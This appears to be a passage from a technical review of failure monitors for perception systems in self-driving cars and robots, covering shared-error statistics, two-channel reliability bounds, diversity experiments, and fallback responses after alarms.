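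"Independence" can mean two things for a monitor. The monitor in this example raises no alarm on 94% of all inputs. If its alarms were statistically independent of the detector's failures, it would also miss 94% of those failures and be useless. Engineers want the alarms to depend on the detector's failures as strongly as possible, but they want to avoid having the same cause produce both a failure and a missed alarm.

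For the same reason, error correlation is a poor measure of how well a monitor works. A monitor's errors include false alarms, so the correlation changes with the alarm threshold. Based on the rates that Yatbaz and colleagues published for TRIM, the correlation between its errors and CenterPoint's is about +0.21 at 50% recall and −0.39 at 90% recall. The correlation is negative at 90% recall because TRIM is wrong far more often on good frames than on failures, so it doesn't show that TRIM is usefully better than a monitor with independent errors. The miss rate on real failures is a better measure because it excludes false alarms.

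### A simple channel that might be perfect

*Reasoning About The Reliability Of Diverse Two-Channel Systems* (Littlewood and Rushby, 2012) shows a way to multiply two probabilities without assuming that failures are independent. The idea came from Sizewell B, a British nuclear power plant with two systems that can shut down the reactor. The primary system runs about 100,000 lines of code, and the plant's safety requirements allowed it to fail on at most one demand in 1,000. The secondary system is hard-wired and much simpler, so engineers could plausibly argue that its design has no faults.

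Littlewood and Rushby call a channel "perfect" if it will never fail, however long it operates. Let *p*_A be the probability that the complex channel, A, fails on a random demand. Let *p*_B be the probability that the simple channel, B, is imperfect, meaning that there is at least one demand on which it would fail. The argument is as follows:

1. The whole system can fail only if A fails and B is imperfect.
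2. To be cautious, assume that an imperfect B fails every time A does.
3. Whether B is imperfect depends on its design and does not change from one demand to the next. A's failure on a particular demand therefore has no bearing on the probability that B is imperfect.
4. The probability that the system fails is therefore at most *p*_A × *p*_B.

Eckhardt and Lee found that if A fails, the demand is probably a hard one, so B is more likely to fail on it too. The third step avoids this problem because a demand's difficulty does not affect whether B's design contains a fault.

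Some causes can still defeat both channels, such as a mistake in the requirements. Littlewood and Rushby give these a separate probability, *C*, and the bound becomes

*C* + (1 − *C*) × *p*_A × *p*_B.

With *C* = 10⁻⁵, *p*_A = 10⁻³ and *p*_B = 10⁻², the system fails on at most about two demands in 100,000. Half of that comes from *C*, and improving either channel would not reduce that half.

The assessors will not know *p*_A and *p*_B exactly. Littlewood and Rushby describe the rule "multiply the claims and add the doubts" for this case. If assessors are 95% confident that *p*_A is below 10⁻⁴ and 90% confident that *p*_B is below 10⁻⁴, they can be 85% confident that the system's failure probability is below 10⁻⁸.

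The paper extends the argument to a monitor that watches a complex system. The rate of undetected failures is then at most

*M* + *F* × *p*_B,

where *M* is the rate of failures caused by anything the two share, such as a sensor, and *F* is the rate of the system's other failures. Suppose a tenth of a detector's failures happen because the camera image contains no trace of the pedestrian, and the monitor uses the same camera. Even a perfect monitor can't bring this bound below a tenth of the original failure rate.

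### Why a learned monitor cannot use the argument

A learned monitor can't plausibly be perfect. Such monitors normally miss some failures in testing, and Littlewood and Rushby note that a single test failure rules out a claim of perfection. If *p*_B, the probability that the monitor is imperfect, is 1, the bound is no better than it would be without a monitor.

Replacing the network with a simple, formally verified program does not fully solve the problem of shared errors. Such a program checks a property that is only a sign that the detector may be failing, such as whether the image is darker than a set limit. Littlewood and Rushby note that a property can indicate the real problem better in some situations than in others, so engineers have to assess how reliable it is rather than whether it is perfect.

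One example is American Airlines Flight 903, an Airbus A300 that stalled in 1997. One of its monitors was designed to treat a roll rate above 40 degrees a second as a sign of faulty data and trigger an automatic reset. The aircraft really was rolling that fast, so the monitor triggered the reset as specified, and the pilots' main instrument displays went blank while they were trying to recover.

The argument can still support narrow claims. A short program could plausibly be perfect at checking whether the detector has produced no output for 200 milliseconds, or whether every pixel in the image is black. Engineers could use the product of the two probabilities for those failures and the learned monitor's measured miss rate for the rest.

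### Mobileye's approximate independence

Mobileye, a maker of driver-assistance systems, has proposed a weaker condition than independence. Two errors are "one-sided *c*-approximately independent" if

P(both happen) ≤ *c* × P(one happens) × P(the other happens).

The condition is one-sided because it limits how much more often the errors coincide than independence predicts, but not how much less often. With *c* = 1, the pair is at least as good as a pair with independent errors.

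Mobileye applies this to three subsystems that use different technologies and vote on whether a situation is dangerous. If each subsystem has a probability of at most *p* of missing a danger and at most *p* of reporting a false one, the chance that the majority makes either error is at most 6*cp*². For a target of one error in a billion, Mobileye suggests that engineers could test each subsystem on roughly 100,000 examples, whereas testing the complete system would take about a billion.

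The company argues that *c* is small because one cause can lead to opposite errors. Bad weather may make a camera miss a car but make a lidar report an object that isn't there, because the laser reflects off particles in the air. This is a good reason to count misses and false detections separately. The argument is weaker for a monitor that shares the detector's camera, because darkness can make both fail.

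The proposal also depends heavily on the value of *c*. For two subsystems with the same error rate, the earlier formula gives

*c* = 1 + ρ(1 − *p*)/*p*.

With *p* = 10⁻⁵ and a correlation of only 0.01, *c* is about 1,000, and the limit on the system's error probability is 600 times the target. Meeting the target requires *c* to be below about 1.7, and therefore the correlation to be below about 0.000007. Engineers need evidence that the correlation is almost zero, even though the assumption looks modest when stated in terms of *c*.

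### The cost of proof

The calculation in the earlier example of 59 failures generalizes. If a monitor catches all of *n* independent failures, engineers can be 95% confident that its miss rate is no higher than roughly 3/*n*, because (1 − 3/*n*)ⁿ is about 5%. Catching 300 out of 300 failures supports a miss rate of at most 1%, and supporting a limit of 0.1% requires catching 3,000 out of 3,000.

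At 99% confidence, the limit is about 4.6/*n*. *Modelling software design diversity* uses the same calculation for whole systems. To be 99% confident that a protection system fails on at most one demand in 1,000, engineers need about 4,600 demands without a failure, or about 46,000 for one in 10,000. The review reports that engineers completed a test of this kind for Sizewell B's primary system.

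Testing the monitor separately doesn't reduce the amount of data needed. Suppose a detector fails on one input in 1,000, and engineers want to show that at most one input in a million has an undetected failure. They must show that the monitor misses at most 0.1% of failures, which requires it to catch 3,000 failures without missing any. Finding 3,000 failures takes about three million inputs. Testing the detector and monitor together would also require about three million inputs without an undetected failure.

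If two detectors' errors were independent, it would be much easier to show that they are wrong together on at most one input in a million. Engineers would only need to show that each is wrong on at most one in 1,000. To be 95% confident in both results together, they would have to test each detector on about 3,700 inputs and find no errors.

Gottschalk and colleagues calculated what this would mean for automated driving, with a target of one tenth as many fatal accidents as human drivers cause in Germany. Even under their most favourable assumptions, testing perception directly would require 1.5 trillion labelled frames. They estimate that labelling them would cost 1.16 trillion euros, a third of Germany's economic output in 2019.

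| Assumption about two subsystems | Labelled frames needed |
|---|---|
| No credit for redundancy | 1.5 trillion |
| Error correlation of 0.01 | 37 billion |
| Independent errors | 52 million |

But engineers would first have to prove that the errors are independent, or nearly so. If the true correlation is zero, the estimate from *N* inputs has a standard error of about 1/√*N*. To benefit fully from redundancy, the correlation must be no larger than about *p*, so engineers need

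*z*/√*N* ≤ *p*, or *N* ≥ *z*²/*p*²,

where *z* depends on the confidence level. For a one-sided limit at 95% confidence, *z*² is 2.7. With *p* = 0.001, this comes to 2.7 million inputs, almost the same as the three million for testing the whole system directly. Gottschalk and colleagues conclude that proving near-zero correlation brings back the data requirements that redundancy was supposed to avoid.

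With *p* = 0.001, both detectors are wrong on one input in a million if the correlation is 0, and on two in a million if it is 0.001. Telling these rates apart requires testing millions of inputs, because the two cases differ only in how often the detectors are wrong together.

Modest claims require much less testing. To support a miss rate of 1%, engineers need 300 independent failures, or about 300,000 inputs if the detector fails on one in 1,000. They don't have to assume anything about correlation, because the test uses the detector's own failures. However, consecutive frames often repeat the same failure, so collecting 300 independent ones may take much more driving than 300,000 frames.

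Retraining either component can invalidate the proof. Bloomfield and colleagues retrained a network that detects attacks in internet traffic, and its accuracy rose from 97.7% to 99%, but the new version was wrong on 784 of the 170,603 test cases that the old version had got right. They point out that, in a vehicle, these new errors could fall on inputs where the network used to compensate for another channel's failures. Each component could then pass its own tests even though the pair had more shared errors than before.

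## Testing whether separate data, architectures or sensors reduce shared errors

Theory predicts that two components will share errors on difficult inputs, but only experiments can show how many. In an early experiment by Knight and Leveson, students at two universities wrote 27 programs for the same missile-defence task. Each program had to pass 200 tests before the main run of a million random inputs. The programs failed together far too often for their failures to be independent.

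*N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (Ron, Baudry and Monperrus, 2026) repeated the experiment with AI coding agents as the programmers. It used five agent systems, 23 language models and three programming languages, and 48 of the 69 attempts passed the 200 tests. At least two programs failed together on 429 of the million inputs, compared with the 115 expected if the programs failed independently.

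Using a different agent system helped only a little. When both programs in a pair had failures, they failed on exactly the same inputs in 65% of pairs from the same system and 55% of pairs from different systems. Most of the faulty programs made the same geometry mistake. They had to check whether three points fit inside a circle of a given size, but they measured the circle that passes through all three points, which can be larger than the smallest circle that contains them.

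Majority votes among three programs still reduced failures, to 131 inputs on average, compared with 387 for single programs. However, one bad program caused more than half of the failures, and two better programs can easily outvote it. Bloomfield and colleagues report that in earlier experiments with human programmers, adding a second, different program typically made failures 10 to 100 times rarer.

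### Varying data and architecture separately

Gottschalk and colleagues trained pairs of small image classifiers and separately varied the training images, the architecture and the method for choosing random starting weights. The tasks were to recognise 26 handwritten letters (the EMNIST dataset) and ten kinds of object in small photographs (CIFAR-10).

For separate data, the training images were split into two halves with no overlap. For separate architectures, one network had three convolutional layers and the other had two. Each combination was repeated ten times. In the table below, the "both wrong" columns are calculated from the published correlations and accuracies.

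| The two networks differ in | Letters: correlation | Letters: accuracy | Letters: both wrong | Photos: correlation | Photos: accuracy | Photos: both wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing but chance | 0.71 | 91.2% | 6.5% | 0.73 | 72.3% | 22.3% |
| Starting-weight method | 0.71 | 91.2% | 6.5% | 0.74 | 72.2% | 22.6% |
| Architecture | 0.71 | 91.1% | 6.5% | 0.74 | 72.1% | 22.7% |
| Training images | 0.58 | 89.7% | 6.5% | 0.66 | 66.1% | 26.3% |
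| All three | 0.58 | 89.6% | 6.5% | 0.65 | 66.3% | 25.9% |

Training the two networks on separate images clearly lowered the correlation between their errors, while using a different architecture made almost no difference. But separate images did not reduce the number of shared errors, which stayed the same on letters and rose on photographs. The correlation fell because each network made more errors that the other did not.

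Accuracy on photographs fell from 72% with shared data to 66% with separate data, which is puzzling. Gottschalk and colleagues write that they trained every network on only half of the images to keep the comparison fair. If so, a network's accuracy should not depend on which half its partner trained on. The networks with shared data may have trained on more images. In that case, the experiment compares separate data with a larger amount of shared data, and doesn't show how separate data would affect shared errors at equal accuracy.

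Both halves also came from the same collection. A detector and monitor trained on data from different cities or seasons could differ more than these networks did.

*Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (Gorbett, Shaham and Jana, 2026) also found that error correlation can fall without a similar fall in shared errors, in this case among language models that judge whether claims are true. With one method of reading the models' judgements, pairing models from different families instead of the same family lowered the error correlation from 0.36 to 0.26, but the share of false claims that both models accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With another method, the correlation also fell, but the share rose from 8.4% to 8.9%.

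### Why confident errors coincide

Gottschalk and colleagues then sorted the test images into eight equal groups by how confident the two networks were. In the most confident groups, the correlation between the networks' errors was 0.99 or 1.0, even for networks trained on separate images. In the least confident group, the correlation for networks that differed in all three ways was 0.27 on letters and 0.23 on photographs.

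This looks alarming, since confident shared errors are the ones that a check for disagreement can't catch. However, there are several less worrying explanations:

- **Wrong labels.** If somebody labelled a "q" as a "g", two good networks will both confidently answer "q", and both will count as wrong.
- **Few errors.** Each group of photographs contains 1,250 images, and the most confident group may include only a handful of errors. If both networks make the same three errors, the correlation is 1. If one of them makes a single extra error, it falls to 0.87. Repeating the training doesn't add new test photographs.
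- **The grouping itself.** Two networks that are both very confident about an image usually give the same answer. They are then either both right or both wrong, which produces a correlation of 1.

Checking the labels of the confident errors would show how many are real, but Gottschalk and colleagues don't report doing this. Their statistical tests ruled out independence even in the least confident group.

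### Training networks to make different errors

Gottschalk and colleagues also tried to reduce the correlation directly, by adding a penalty to the training loss. If the first network wrongly calls a letter "g", the penalty is

−log(1 − *p*),

where *p* is the probability that the second network gives to "g". The penalty grows as the second network moves towards the same wrong answer. A matching penalty applies to the first network when the second is wrong, and a weight λ sets how much the penalties count compared with ordinary accuracy.

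A moderate weight of 7.5 lowered the correlation on letters to about 0.5. The two networks' combined accuracy rose by almost one percentage point from about 93.5%, although each network became slightly less accurate on its own. With a weight of 200, the correlation fell below 0.3, but average accuracy dropped from 91% to about 72%.

With five networks, a weight of 100 reduced the mean correlation from 0.70 to 0.43, largely by making some of the networks much less accurate. Individual accuracies ranged from 39% to 91%, and the share of letters that at least one network recognised fell from 96% to 93%. Low correlation is therefore a poor goal by itself, because a useless network that guesses at random also makes errors that are uncorrelated with those of other networks.

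Giving networks different views of the same object worked better. Gottschalk and colleagues took three-dimensional models of handwritten digits and gave each of five networks a flat image from a different angle. The mean correlation between their errors was only 0.24 without special training, and the penalties did not improve the combined result. The individual networks were right 70% to 82% of the time, while their combined answer was right 89% of the time. On letters, where all five networks received the same image, combining them raised accuracy only from 91% to 92%.

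The digit task was different and had far fewer training examples, so the different angles may not explain the whole drop in correlation. Five networks with the same view of these digits would have been the right comparison.

### Pairs of object detectors

Architecture seems to matter much more in a recent test of complete object detectors. In *Reliability Characterization for N-version Object Detection*, Nagao and Machida (2026) ran seven detectors on images from the CARLA driving simulator and compared all 21 pairs.

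For each image, they listed every real object and every false detection by either detector. An item counts as a shared error if both detectors missed the same real object or both reported the same false one. The measure is

shared errors / (real objects + false detections by either detector),

averaged over all images. A false detection that both detectors make counts once in the denominator. Nagao and Machida publish one minus this average, under the name "coverage of errors". The table below converts their results back into errors. Its last column divides the first percentage by the second, so it is approximate.

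| Pair | Both wrong | At least one wrong | Shared part of all errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| YOLOv8n and YOLOv11n | 14.5% | 23.2% | 63% |
| YOLOv8n and SSD | 15.3% | 27.5% | 56% |
| YOLOv8n and RetinaNet | 10.0% | 23.9% | 42% |
| YOLOv8n and RT-DETR | 9.6% | 27.5% | 35% |
| YOLOv8n and FCOS | 7.8% | 27.1% | 29% |
| FCOS and SSD | 7.1% | 32.2% | 22% |

Replacing the second YOLO model with FCOS nearly halved the shared errors. Nagao and Machida conclude that pairs of models with different architectures compensate better for each other's errors.

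A weakness of the measure is that a detector can improve its score by making more false detections. Suppose an image contains 10 pedestrians and both detectors miss the same two. The shared-error rate is 2/10, or 20%. If one detector also reports 10 pedestrians who aren't there, the rate falls to 2/20, or 10%, even though both detectors still miss the same two people.

This weakness probably doesn't explain the whole advantage of FCOS. The ratio of shared errors to objects that both detectors found excludes false detections made by only one detector. The two YOLO models had about 19 shared errors for every 100 objects they both found, while YOLOv8n and FCOS had about 11. The published figures don't show how many of these errors were missed objects, which matter most for collisions.

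It is less clear that architecture is the reason. SSD has a different architecture from YOLOv8n, but the two shared slightly more errors than the two YOLO models did. FCOS had a low rate of shared errors with every partner, between 7.1% and 8.7%, but it was also one of the most accurate detectors in the test, while SSD was the least accurate. A pair can't share more errors than its better member makes, so an accurate partner lowers the number of shared errors even if its architecture is similar.

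### Why architecture mattered in one test and not the other

The two experiments changed architecture by very different amounts. Gottschalk and colleagues added one layer to a small network. FCOS and YOLOv8n differ in their backbones, their size and how they were designed to learn, so they may use different image features. Detection also allows more kinds of error than classification. Two detectors can both detect a car, but one may draw a loose box around it or report it twice, and such errors depend heavily on the detector's design.

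Nagao and Machida's test also did not isolate the effect of architecture, because the detectors differed in accuracy and probably in training settings. A fair test would compare different architectures that have the same accuracy and were trained on the same images.

Gontijo-Lopes, Dauphin and Cubuk (2021), in *No One Representation to Rule Them All*, came closer to this with 82 image classifiers. For most comparisons, they used only models that were right on 74% to 78% of the images in ImageNet. They then counted the images on which exactly one model of a pair was right. If *p*₁ and *p*₂ are the two error rates and *D* is this share of images,

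share on which both are wrong = (*p*₁ + *p*₂ − *D*) / 2.

At equal accuracy, a larger *D* therefore means fewer shared errors. *D* was smallest for models that differed only in their random starting weights. It was progressively larger for models with different training settings, architectures, training objectives and datasets, in that order.

Architecture therefore makes a difference, but a new dataset makes a larger one. The models with new datasets, such as CLIP, had trained on huge, separately collected image sets, and many also had a different training objective. CLIP was better at recognising human-made things, while a standard ImageNet model was better at nature. Splitting one dataset in half, as Gottschalk and colleagues did, is unlikely to produce such specialisation.

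### Agreement between large pretrained models

Engineers often build both detectors and monitors on large pretrained models, so two components can have a common origin even if different companies supply them. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) describes an extreme case in which two language models, one from Google and one from Writer, gave the same wrong answer to 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong, although neither company had announced a connection. For a vehicle, engineers would need to ask each supplier which pretrained weights and datasets its component started from.

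Vision models can also make the same errors without a common origin. Geirhos, Narayanappa and colleagues (2021), in *Partial success in closing the gap between human and machine vision*, tested 52 models and 90 people on images with noise, blur and other distortions. Most models made errors on the same images, even when their training objectives were very different, while people made different errors. This supports using people to label failures, since a second network is more likely than a person to repeat the first one's mistakes.

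Agreement is also weak evidence that a model is right. *Medical foundation models converge less under label supervision* (2026) compared how 18 pretrained models represent chest X-rays. Models that agreed more with the others were not significantly more accurate. Three models made for medical images were among both the four that agreed least with the rest and the four most accurate. This test compared the models' internal representations rather than their errors, but KGFP also uses internal representations to compare a detector with a general-purpose model.

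### Cameras, lidar and radar

A different sensor can supply information that the camera image doesn't contain. In *Mining Cross-Modal Perception Gaps in Autonomous Driving*, Cao, Jaber and colleagues (2026) ran a camera-only detector and a lidar-only detector on the same nuScenes recordings and noted whether both, one or neither found each of 187,544 annotated objects. The last two columns below are calculated from their results.

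| Distance | Camera misses | Lidar misses | Both miss | Both would miss if independent | Error correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under 10 m | 18.7% | 15.6% | 5.2% | 2.9% | 0.16 |
| 10–30 m | 42.5% | 31.0% | 19.7% | 13.2% | 0.29 |
| 30–50 m | 62.1% | 42.9% | 35.2% | 26.6% | 0.36 |
| Over 50 m | 77.1% | 62.1% | 58.3% | 47.9% | 0.51 |
| All distances | 53.6% | 39.8% | 31.2% | 21.3% | 0.40 |

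The lidar detector found 72% of the objects that the camera detector missed within 10 metres, but only 24% of those it missed beyond 50 metres. Distant objects are harder for both sensors to detect because they cover fewer pixels and reflect fewer laser pulses. This partly explains why the correlation is higher over all distances than at close range. But even within 10 metres, both detectors missed the same object almost twice as often as they would if their errors were independent.

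These miss rates are high partly because a detected box counted as a match only if it overlapped the real one enough when seen from above. A camera detector that placed a pedestrian half a metre too far away could therefore count as missing them. The test may also leave out some shared errors, because nuScenes includes only objects hit by at least one lidar or radar point.

The study did not separate the results by weather or lighting. It therefore doesn't show how much lidar helps on a dark street, where it should have a large advantage because it supplies its own light.

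Radar also works in the dark, but it can be a weak backup. *TransCAR* (2023) reports that the radar in nuScenes missed 36% of cars and 78% of pedestrians. One reason is that the radar's vertical field of view was narrow, so mounting it differently might help.

How engineers combine the sensors matters too. *Benchmarking the Robustness of LiDAR-Camera Fusion for 3D Object Detection* (2022) reports that detectors merging camera and lidar data in one network lost about half of their performance when researchers removed all lidar points from half of the objects, just as lidar-only detectors did. The objects were still visible in the camera images, but the networks had learned to rely mainly on lidar. A monitor that reads such a network's activations might therefore gain little from the camera, while a separate camera-based monitor would at least have to use the image.

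Some faults affect every sensor at once, and *Exteroceptive Sensor Faults in Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) gives software and calibration faults as examples. Software can freeze or delay data before the vehicle combines it. If the recorded position of a sensor is slightly wrong, the vehicle will misjudge where objects are even though each sensor appears to work normally. Engineers can check for these faults directly by comparing timestamps and monitoring whether the sensors are still aligned.

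### The missing experiment on monitors

All of these experiments compare models that do the same task. No published experiment appears to vary a failure monitor's training data and architecture separately and then record which failures each version misses.

*Predicting Model Failure using Saliency Maps in Autonomous Driving Systems* (2019) comes fairly close to testing whether separation reduces shared errors. It compares two monitors for a network that steers a car, one given camera images and the other given saliency maps, which highlight the parts of an image that most influenced the steering network. The saliency-map monitor has the same architecture as the steering network and starts from its trained convolutional layers. The experiment therefore tests which input a monitor should receive, not whether it should have its own data or architecture.

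Other studies changed several things at once. The separate networks that Rahman and colleagues tried had also been trained on different images than the detector had, and the DINO-only monitor also received less detail than KGFP. Both studies reported only overall scores, not which failures each monitor missed.

The results for pairs of detectors may not carry over to monitors, because a monitor can recognise a dark street as risky without finding the pedestrian. A direct test would train four monitors on failure labels for the same detector:

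| | Same architecture as the detector | Different architecture |
|---|---|---|
| **Images from the detector's cities** | Monitor 1 | Monitor 2 |
| **Images from other cities** | Monitor 3 | Monitor 4 |

None of the images should come from the detector's own training set. The researchers would also have to control each monitor's starting weights, because if all four monitors and the detector start from weights trained on ImageNet, they all share that data. With the same number of labelled failures and the same false-alarm rate, differences in the monitors' miss rates would show how much data and architecture each contribute.

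### Measuring shared errors on a particular system

Engineers can't predict from these studies how many errors their own detector and monitor will share. They can measure it as follows:

1. **Collect test drives** that neither the detector nor any of the monitors trained on. Include night, rain and other difficult conditions.
2. **Label the detector's failures** with a reference that is unlikely to make the same errors, such as lidar data and a person who can watch the whole video.
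3. **Count events instead of frames,** so that an object missed in many consecutive frames is one failure.
4. **Set the alarm thresholds** on other recordings, so that all the monitors have about the same false-alarm rate.
5. **Record which failures each monitor misses,** not just how many.
6. **Compare the results by condition,** and look for the cause of each failure that no monitor caught.

Suppose the detector has 200 independent failures in the test. The current monitor misses 50 of them, and a new one with separate training data misses 35. Both miss the same 25:

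| | New monitor raises an alarm | New monitor stays silent |
|---|---|---|
| **Current monitor raises an alarm** | 140 | 10 |
| **Current monitor stays silent** | 25 | 25 |

Only the 35 failures that exactly one monitor missed show which is better. The current monitor missed 25 and the new one missed 10. If the two were equally good, a split at least this uneven would occur less than 2% of the time, so the new monitor is probably better. Using both would still leave 25 other failures without an alarm, because both monitors missed them, and would cause more false alarms than either monitor alone. To compare the pair fairly with a single monitor, engineers should raise the thresholds until the false-alarm rates match, and then count the misses again.

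The next step depends on the 25 failures that both monitors missed. If most of them involve pedestrians who left no trace in the camera image, another camera-based monitor won't help, but a different sensor might. If the pedestrians are clearly visible but in unusual positions, more varied training data is a better choice.

The test can still overlook errors that the reference shares with the detector. Engineers can look for these errors by rechecking a random sample of frames that counted as successes and had no alarm, using another sensor or another person. If they check 300 independent frames and find no missed object, they can be 95% confident that fewer than about 1% of such frames contain one. That limit is too loose to support a strong safety claim, but the check can reveal a common problem. Checking extra frames from dark streets is more likely to find shared errors, but engineers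 should report those results separately because the frames do not represent all driving.

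## Choosing what the robot or vehicle does after an alarm

A correct alarm prevents an accident only if the vehicle has a safe response and enough time to carry it out. *Mission-Level Runtime Assurance Framework for Autonomous Driving* (2026) describes a monitor that starts a fallback controller when a fault threatens a car's task. The fallback had started in all 30 of the unsuccessful test episodes that the paper analyses. The paper concludes that the monitor generally detected the problem, but the fallback couldn't always recover in dense traffic or tight layouts.

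### How much warning a car needs

Suppose a car travels at speed *v*. Its monitor raises an alarm *t*_m seconds after a failure becomes detectable, the brakes take another *t*_b seconds to respond, and the car then slows down at a constant rate *a*. Its stopping distance is

*v* × (*t*_m + *t*_b) + *v*² / (2*a*).

To stop in time, the car needs the alarm at least *t*_b + *v*/(2*a*) seconds before it would reach the obstacle at its current speed. With *t*_m = 0.5 seconds, *t*_b = 0.2 seconds and hard braking at 6 metres per second squared, the results are:

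| Speed | Distance before braking starts | Braking distance | Stopping distance | Warning needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 km/h | 5.8 m | 5.8 m | 11.6 m | 0.9 s |
| 50 km/h | 9.7 m | 16.1 m | 25.8 m | 1.4 s |
| 100 km/h | 19.4 m | 64.3 m | 83.7 m | 2.5 s |

If a pedestrian steps out 20 metres ahead, a car travelling at 50 km/h will still be going about 30 km/h when it hits them. A car that had already slowed to 30 km/h will stop with 8 metres to spare.

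Handing control to a driver requires much more warning than automatic braking. *Learn from experience* (Gurău, Rao and colleagues, 2017) cites research in which drivers took up to 15 seconds to resume control of an automated car and up to 40 seconds to stabilise it. At 50 km/h, the car travels 208 metres in 15 seconds and 556 metres in 40. The BMW monitor's seven seconds of warning would be ample for automatic braking but too short for a slow handover.

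Drivers who are already watching the road can respond faster, but they still need some warning. NHTSA is examining whether Tesla's degradation detection system alerts drivers early enough for them to respond. techyes' *Tesla full self driving nhtsa probe march 2026* (2026) quotes a March 2026 filing in which the agency described crashes where the system gave no alert until "immediately before the crash occurred".

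### Responses in order of cost

A response with only minor drawbacks is worth taking even when a failure is fairly unlikely, but a more disruptive one requires stronger evidence. Engineers can therefore give one monitor several thresholds, such as a low one for slowing down and a high one for stopping.

**Slowing down** shortens the stopping distance and reduces motion blur. A false alarm causes only a short delay, since driving 500 metres at 30 km/h instead of 50 km/h takes 24 seconds longer. But if the detector never finds a pedestrian in the car's path, the car will still hit them, though at a lower speed.

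The robot or vehicle can **change its viewpoint**, as the forest drone does when it moves sideways after an alarm. A new viewpoint can help with glare or an object that blocks the view, but not with thick fog.

The robot can **take a different route**. This adds travel time and works only if the robot can predict the failure before reaching the place where it would happen.

The vehicle can **switch to a simpler system** and keep moving, but with less information. For instance, a simple lidar program may detect an object in the road without recognising it as a cyclist.

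**Hand over to a person.** This takes up somebody's attention and needs the longest warning.

Stopping interrupts or ends the task, and a car that stops in a motorway lane creates a new danger. Engineers therefore aim for a "minimal risk condition", such as being stopped on the hard shoulder. *Contingency Planning for Safety-Critical Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) describes the main difficulty as finding a safe path to that condition that the vehicle can physically follow.

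Stopping is not always the safest response either. *Runtime Safety Filtering for Two-Terminal Hazards in Robotic Battery Recycling* (2026) compared several responses for a robot that came too close to a hazard. Holding still lowered the task success rate by about 0.28 to 0.30 compared with retreating, without measurably improving safety. Two methods that changed the robot's commands as little as possible were less safe than retreating.

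When time is short, a robot may have to stop first and look for a less disruptive option afterwards. *Calibrated Predictive Safety for Heterogeneous Robots* (2026) proposes this order: stop, back up to the last position with a permitted action, plan again, and finally call a person. It also recommends reporting how often a robot uses these fallbacks alongside its collision rate, because a robot that constantly stops can be safe but not useful.

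### Planning a route around predicted errors

Rabiee, Basich and colleagues (2021), in *Competence-Aware Path Planning via Introspective Perception*, connected a perception monitor to a robot's route planner. The robot finds obstacles with a pair of cameras, and the method, CPIP, works as follows:

1. **Predict perception errors.** A network similar to IVOA's examines patches of the left camera's image. It selects those where it gives the depth estimate a more than 50% chance of being wrong.
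2. **Predict navigation failures.** Many depth errors are harmless, so two further networks estimate whether the selected patches will cause the robot to fail. One receives all the patches in their original positions, with the rest of the image blank. The other judges each patch separately. CPIP accepts a predicted failure only if the patch-by-patch network also finds a possible cause.
3. **Update the map.** The map is a network of places and connections. Each connection has an expected travel time and a probability for each type of failure.
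4. **Choose a route.** The planner minimises the expected total time, including the time to recover from failures.

CPIP distinguishes two types of failure. A catastrophic one, such as a collision, ends the task. A non-catastrophic one, such as getting stuck in front of an imaginary obstacle, requires help from a person or another sensor.

Suppose driving down a corridor takes a robot 60 seconds, with a 20% chance of a failure that adds five minutes. The expected time is 60 + 0.2 × 300 = 120 seconds. A detour that takes 90 seconds with a 1% chance of the same failure has an expected time of 93 seconds, so the robot takes the detour.

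A depth camera supplied the labels for perception errors. Interventions by a human operator supplied the labels for navigation failures, and the training images for these came from a fixed period before each intervention. Rabiee and colleagues split the prediction into two stages because navigation failures are rare. A single network that predicted navigation failures directly from whole images did about as well as CPIP in the training environment but much worse in a new one.

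Each time the robot uses a connection, CPIP can combine the new prediction with its earlier estimate by adding log-odds, where the log-odds of a probability *p* are log[*p*/(1 − *p*)]:

new log-odds = previous log-odds + log-odds of the prediction − starting log-odds.

If a connection starts with a failure probability of 1% and the networks predict 60%, the estimate rises to 60%. If they predict 60% again on the next trip, it rises to 99.6%. The formula treats the two predictions as independent evidence, but the networks may have made the same error about the same harmless wall both times. The robot would then avoid that corridor and have few chances to correct the estimate.

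Rabiee and colleagues compared CPIP with a planner that counts past failures on each connection. They ran the tests in a purpose-built maze, on a whole floor of a building and in a simulated city, none of which had supplied training data. The table combines the two types of failure, and avoided failures are counted relative to a planner that ignores the risk of failure.

| Test | Tasks | Completed, CPIP | Completed, failure counting | Failures avoided, CPIP | Failures avoided, failure counting |
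|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maze, real robot | 11 | 100% | 73% | 8 of 8 | 4 of 8 |
| Building floor, real robot | 20 | 100% | 80% | 9 of 9 | 5 of 9 |
| Simulated city | 100 | 97% | 83% | 75 of 78 | 61 of 78 |

In the simulation, CPIP had 3 failures and the counting method had 17. A planner that only counts failures has to fail at a place before it learns to avoid it, which is a serious drawback if the failure is a collision. CPIP also took about as long to complete its tasks as a planner that knew the true failure probabilities.

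In a separate simulated test, CPIP correctly predicted just over 70% of failures. It probably avoided a larger share of failures in the navigation tasks because one correct prediction can keep the robot away from that location on all later tasks. Most of its prediction errors involved causes of failure that looked very different from those in the training data. The real-robot results are encouraging, but they cover only 17 potential failures.

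### Remembering where the detector fails

CPIP bases its predictions on the robot's current camera image. Gurău and colleagues instead used records of past performance to decide when a car should offer to drive itself and when a person should drive. They drove the same route through Milton Keynes, England, eight times over six months, covering 60 kilometres, and ran two pedestrian detectors on the images. A lidar detector supplied the reference labels, so the car needs lidar to build the record but not to use it.

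The record for each place contains the number of correct detections, *k*, and the number of missed or false ones, *m*. Before any observations, every value of the detector's success rate θ is equally likely. Afterwards, θ has a beta distribution with parameters 1 + *k* and 1 + *m*. The detector counts as failing if θ is below a threshold τ. As in the stop-or-go rule, the car weighs the two possible mistakes by their costs, and it offers to drive if

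P(θ ≤ τ) < *L*_deny / (*L*_deny + *L*_offer).

*L*_offer is the loss from offering autonomous driving when the detector is failing, and *L*_deny is the loss from asking a person to drive when the detector is working well.

With τ = 0.6 and *L*_offer = *L*_deny, the car offers to drive if the probability of failure is below 0.5. At a new place this probability is 0.6, so a person drives. After one correct detection it falls to 0.6² = 0.36, and the car offers to drive. If *L*_offer is three times *L*_deny, the limit falls to 0.25 and the car needs two correct detections, since 0.6³ = 0.216. One or two detections are very little evidence for letting a car drive itself, so a practical system would need stricter settings.

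One version of the method uses all earlier observations near the car's GPS position. The other also matches the current image with earlier ones, so it compares a dark street with earlier images of the same street in the dark. When both versions allowed the same amount of automated driving with the older detector, the version with image matching led to fewer mistakes.

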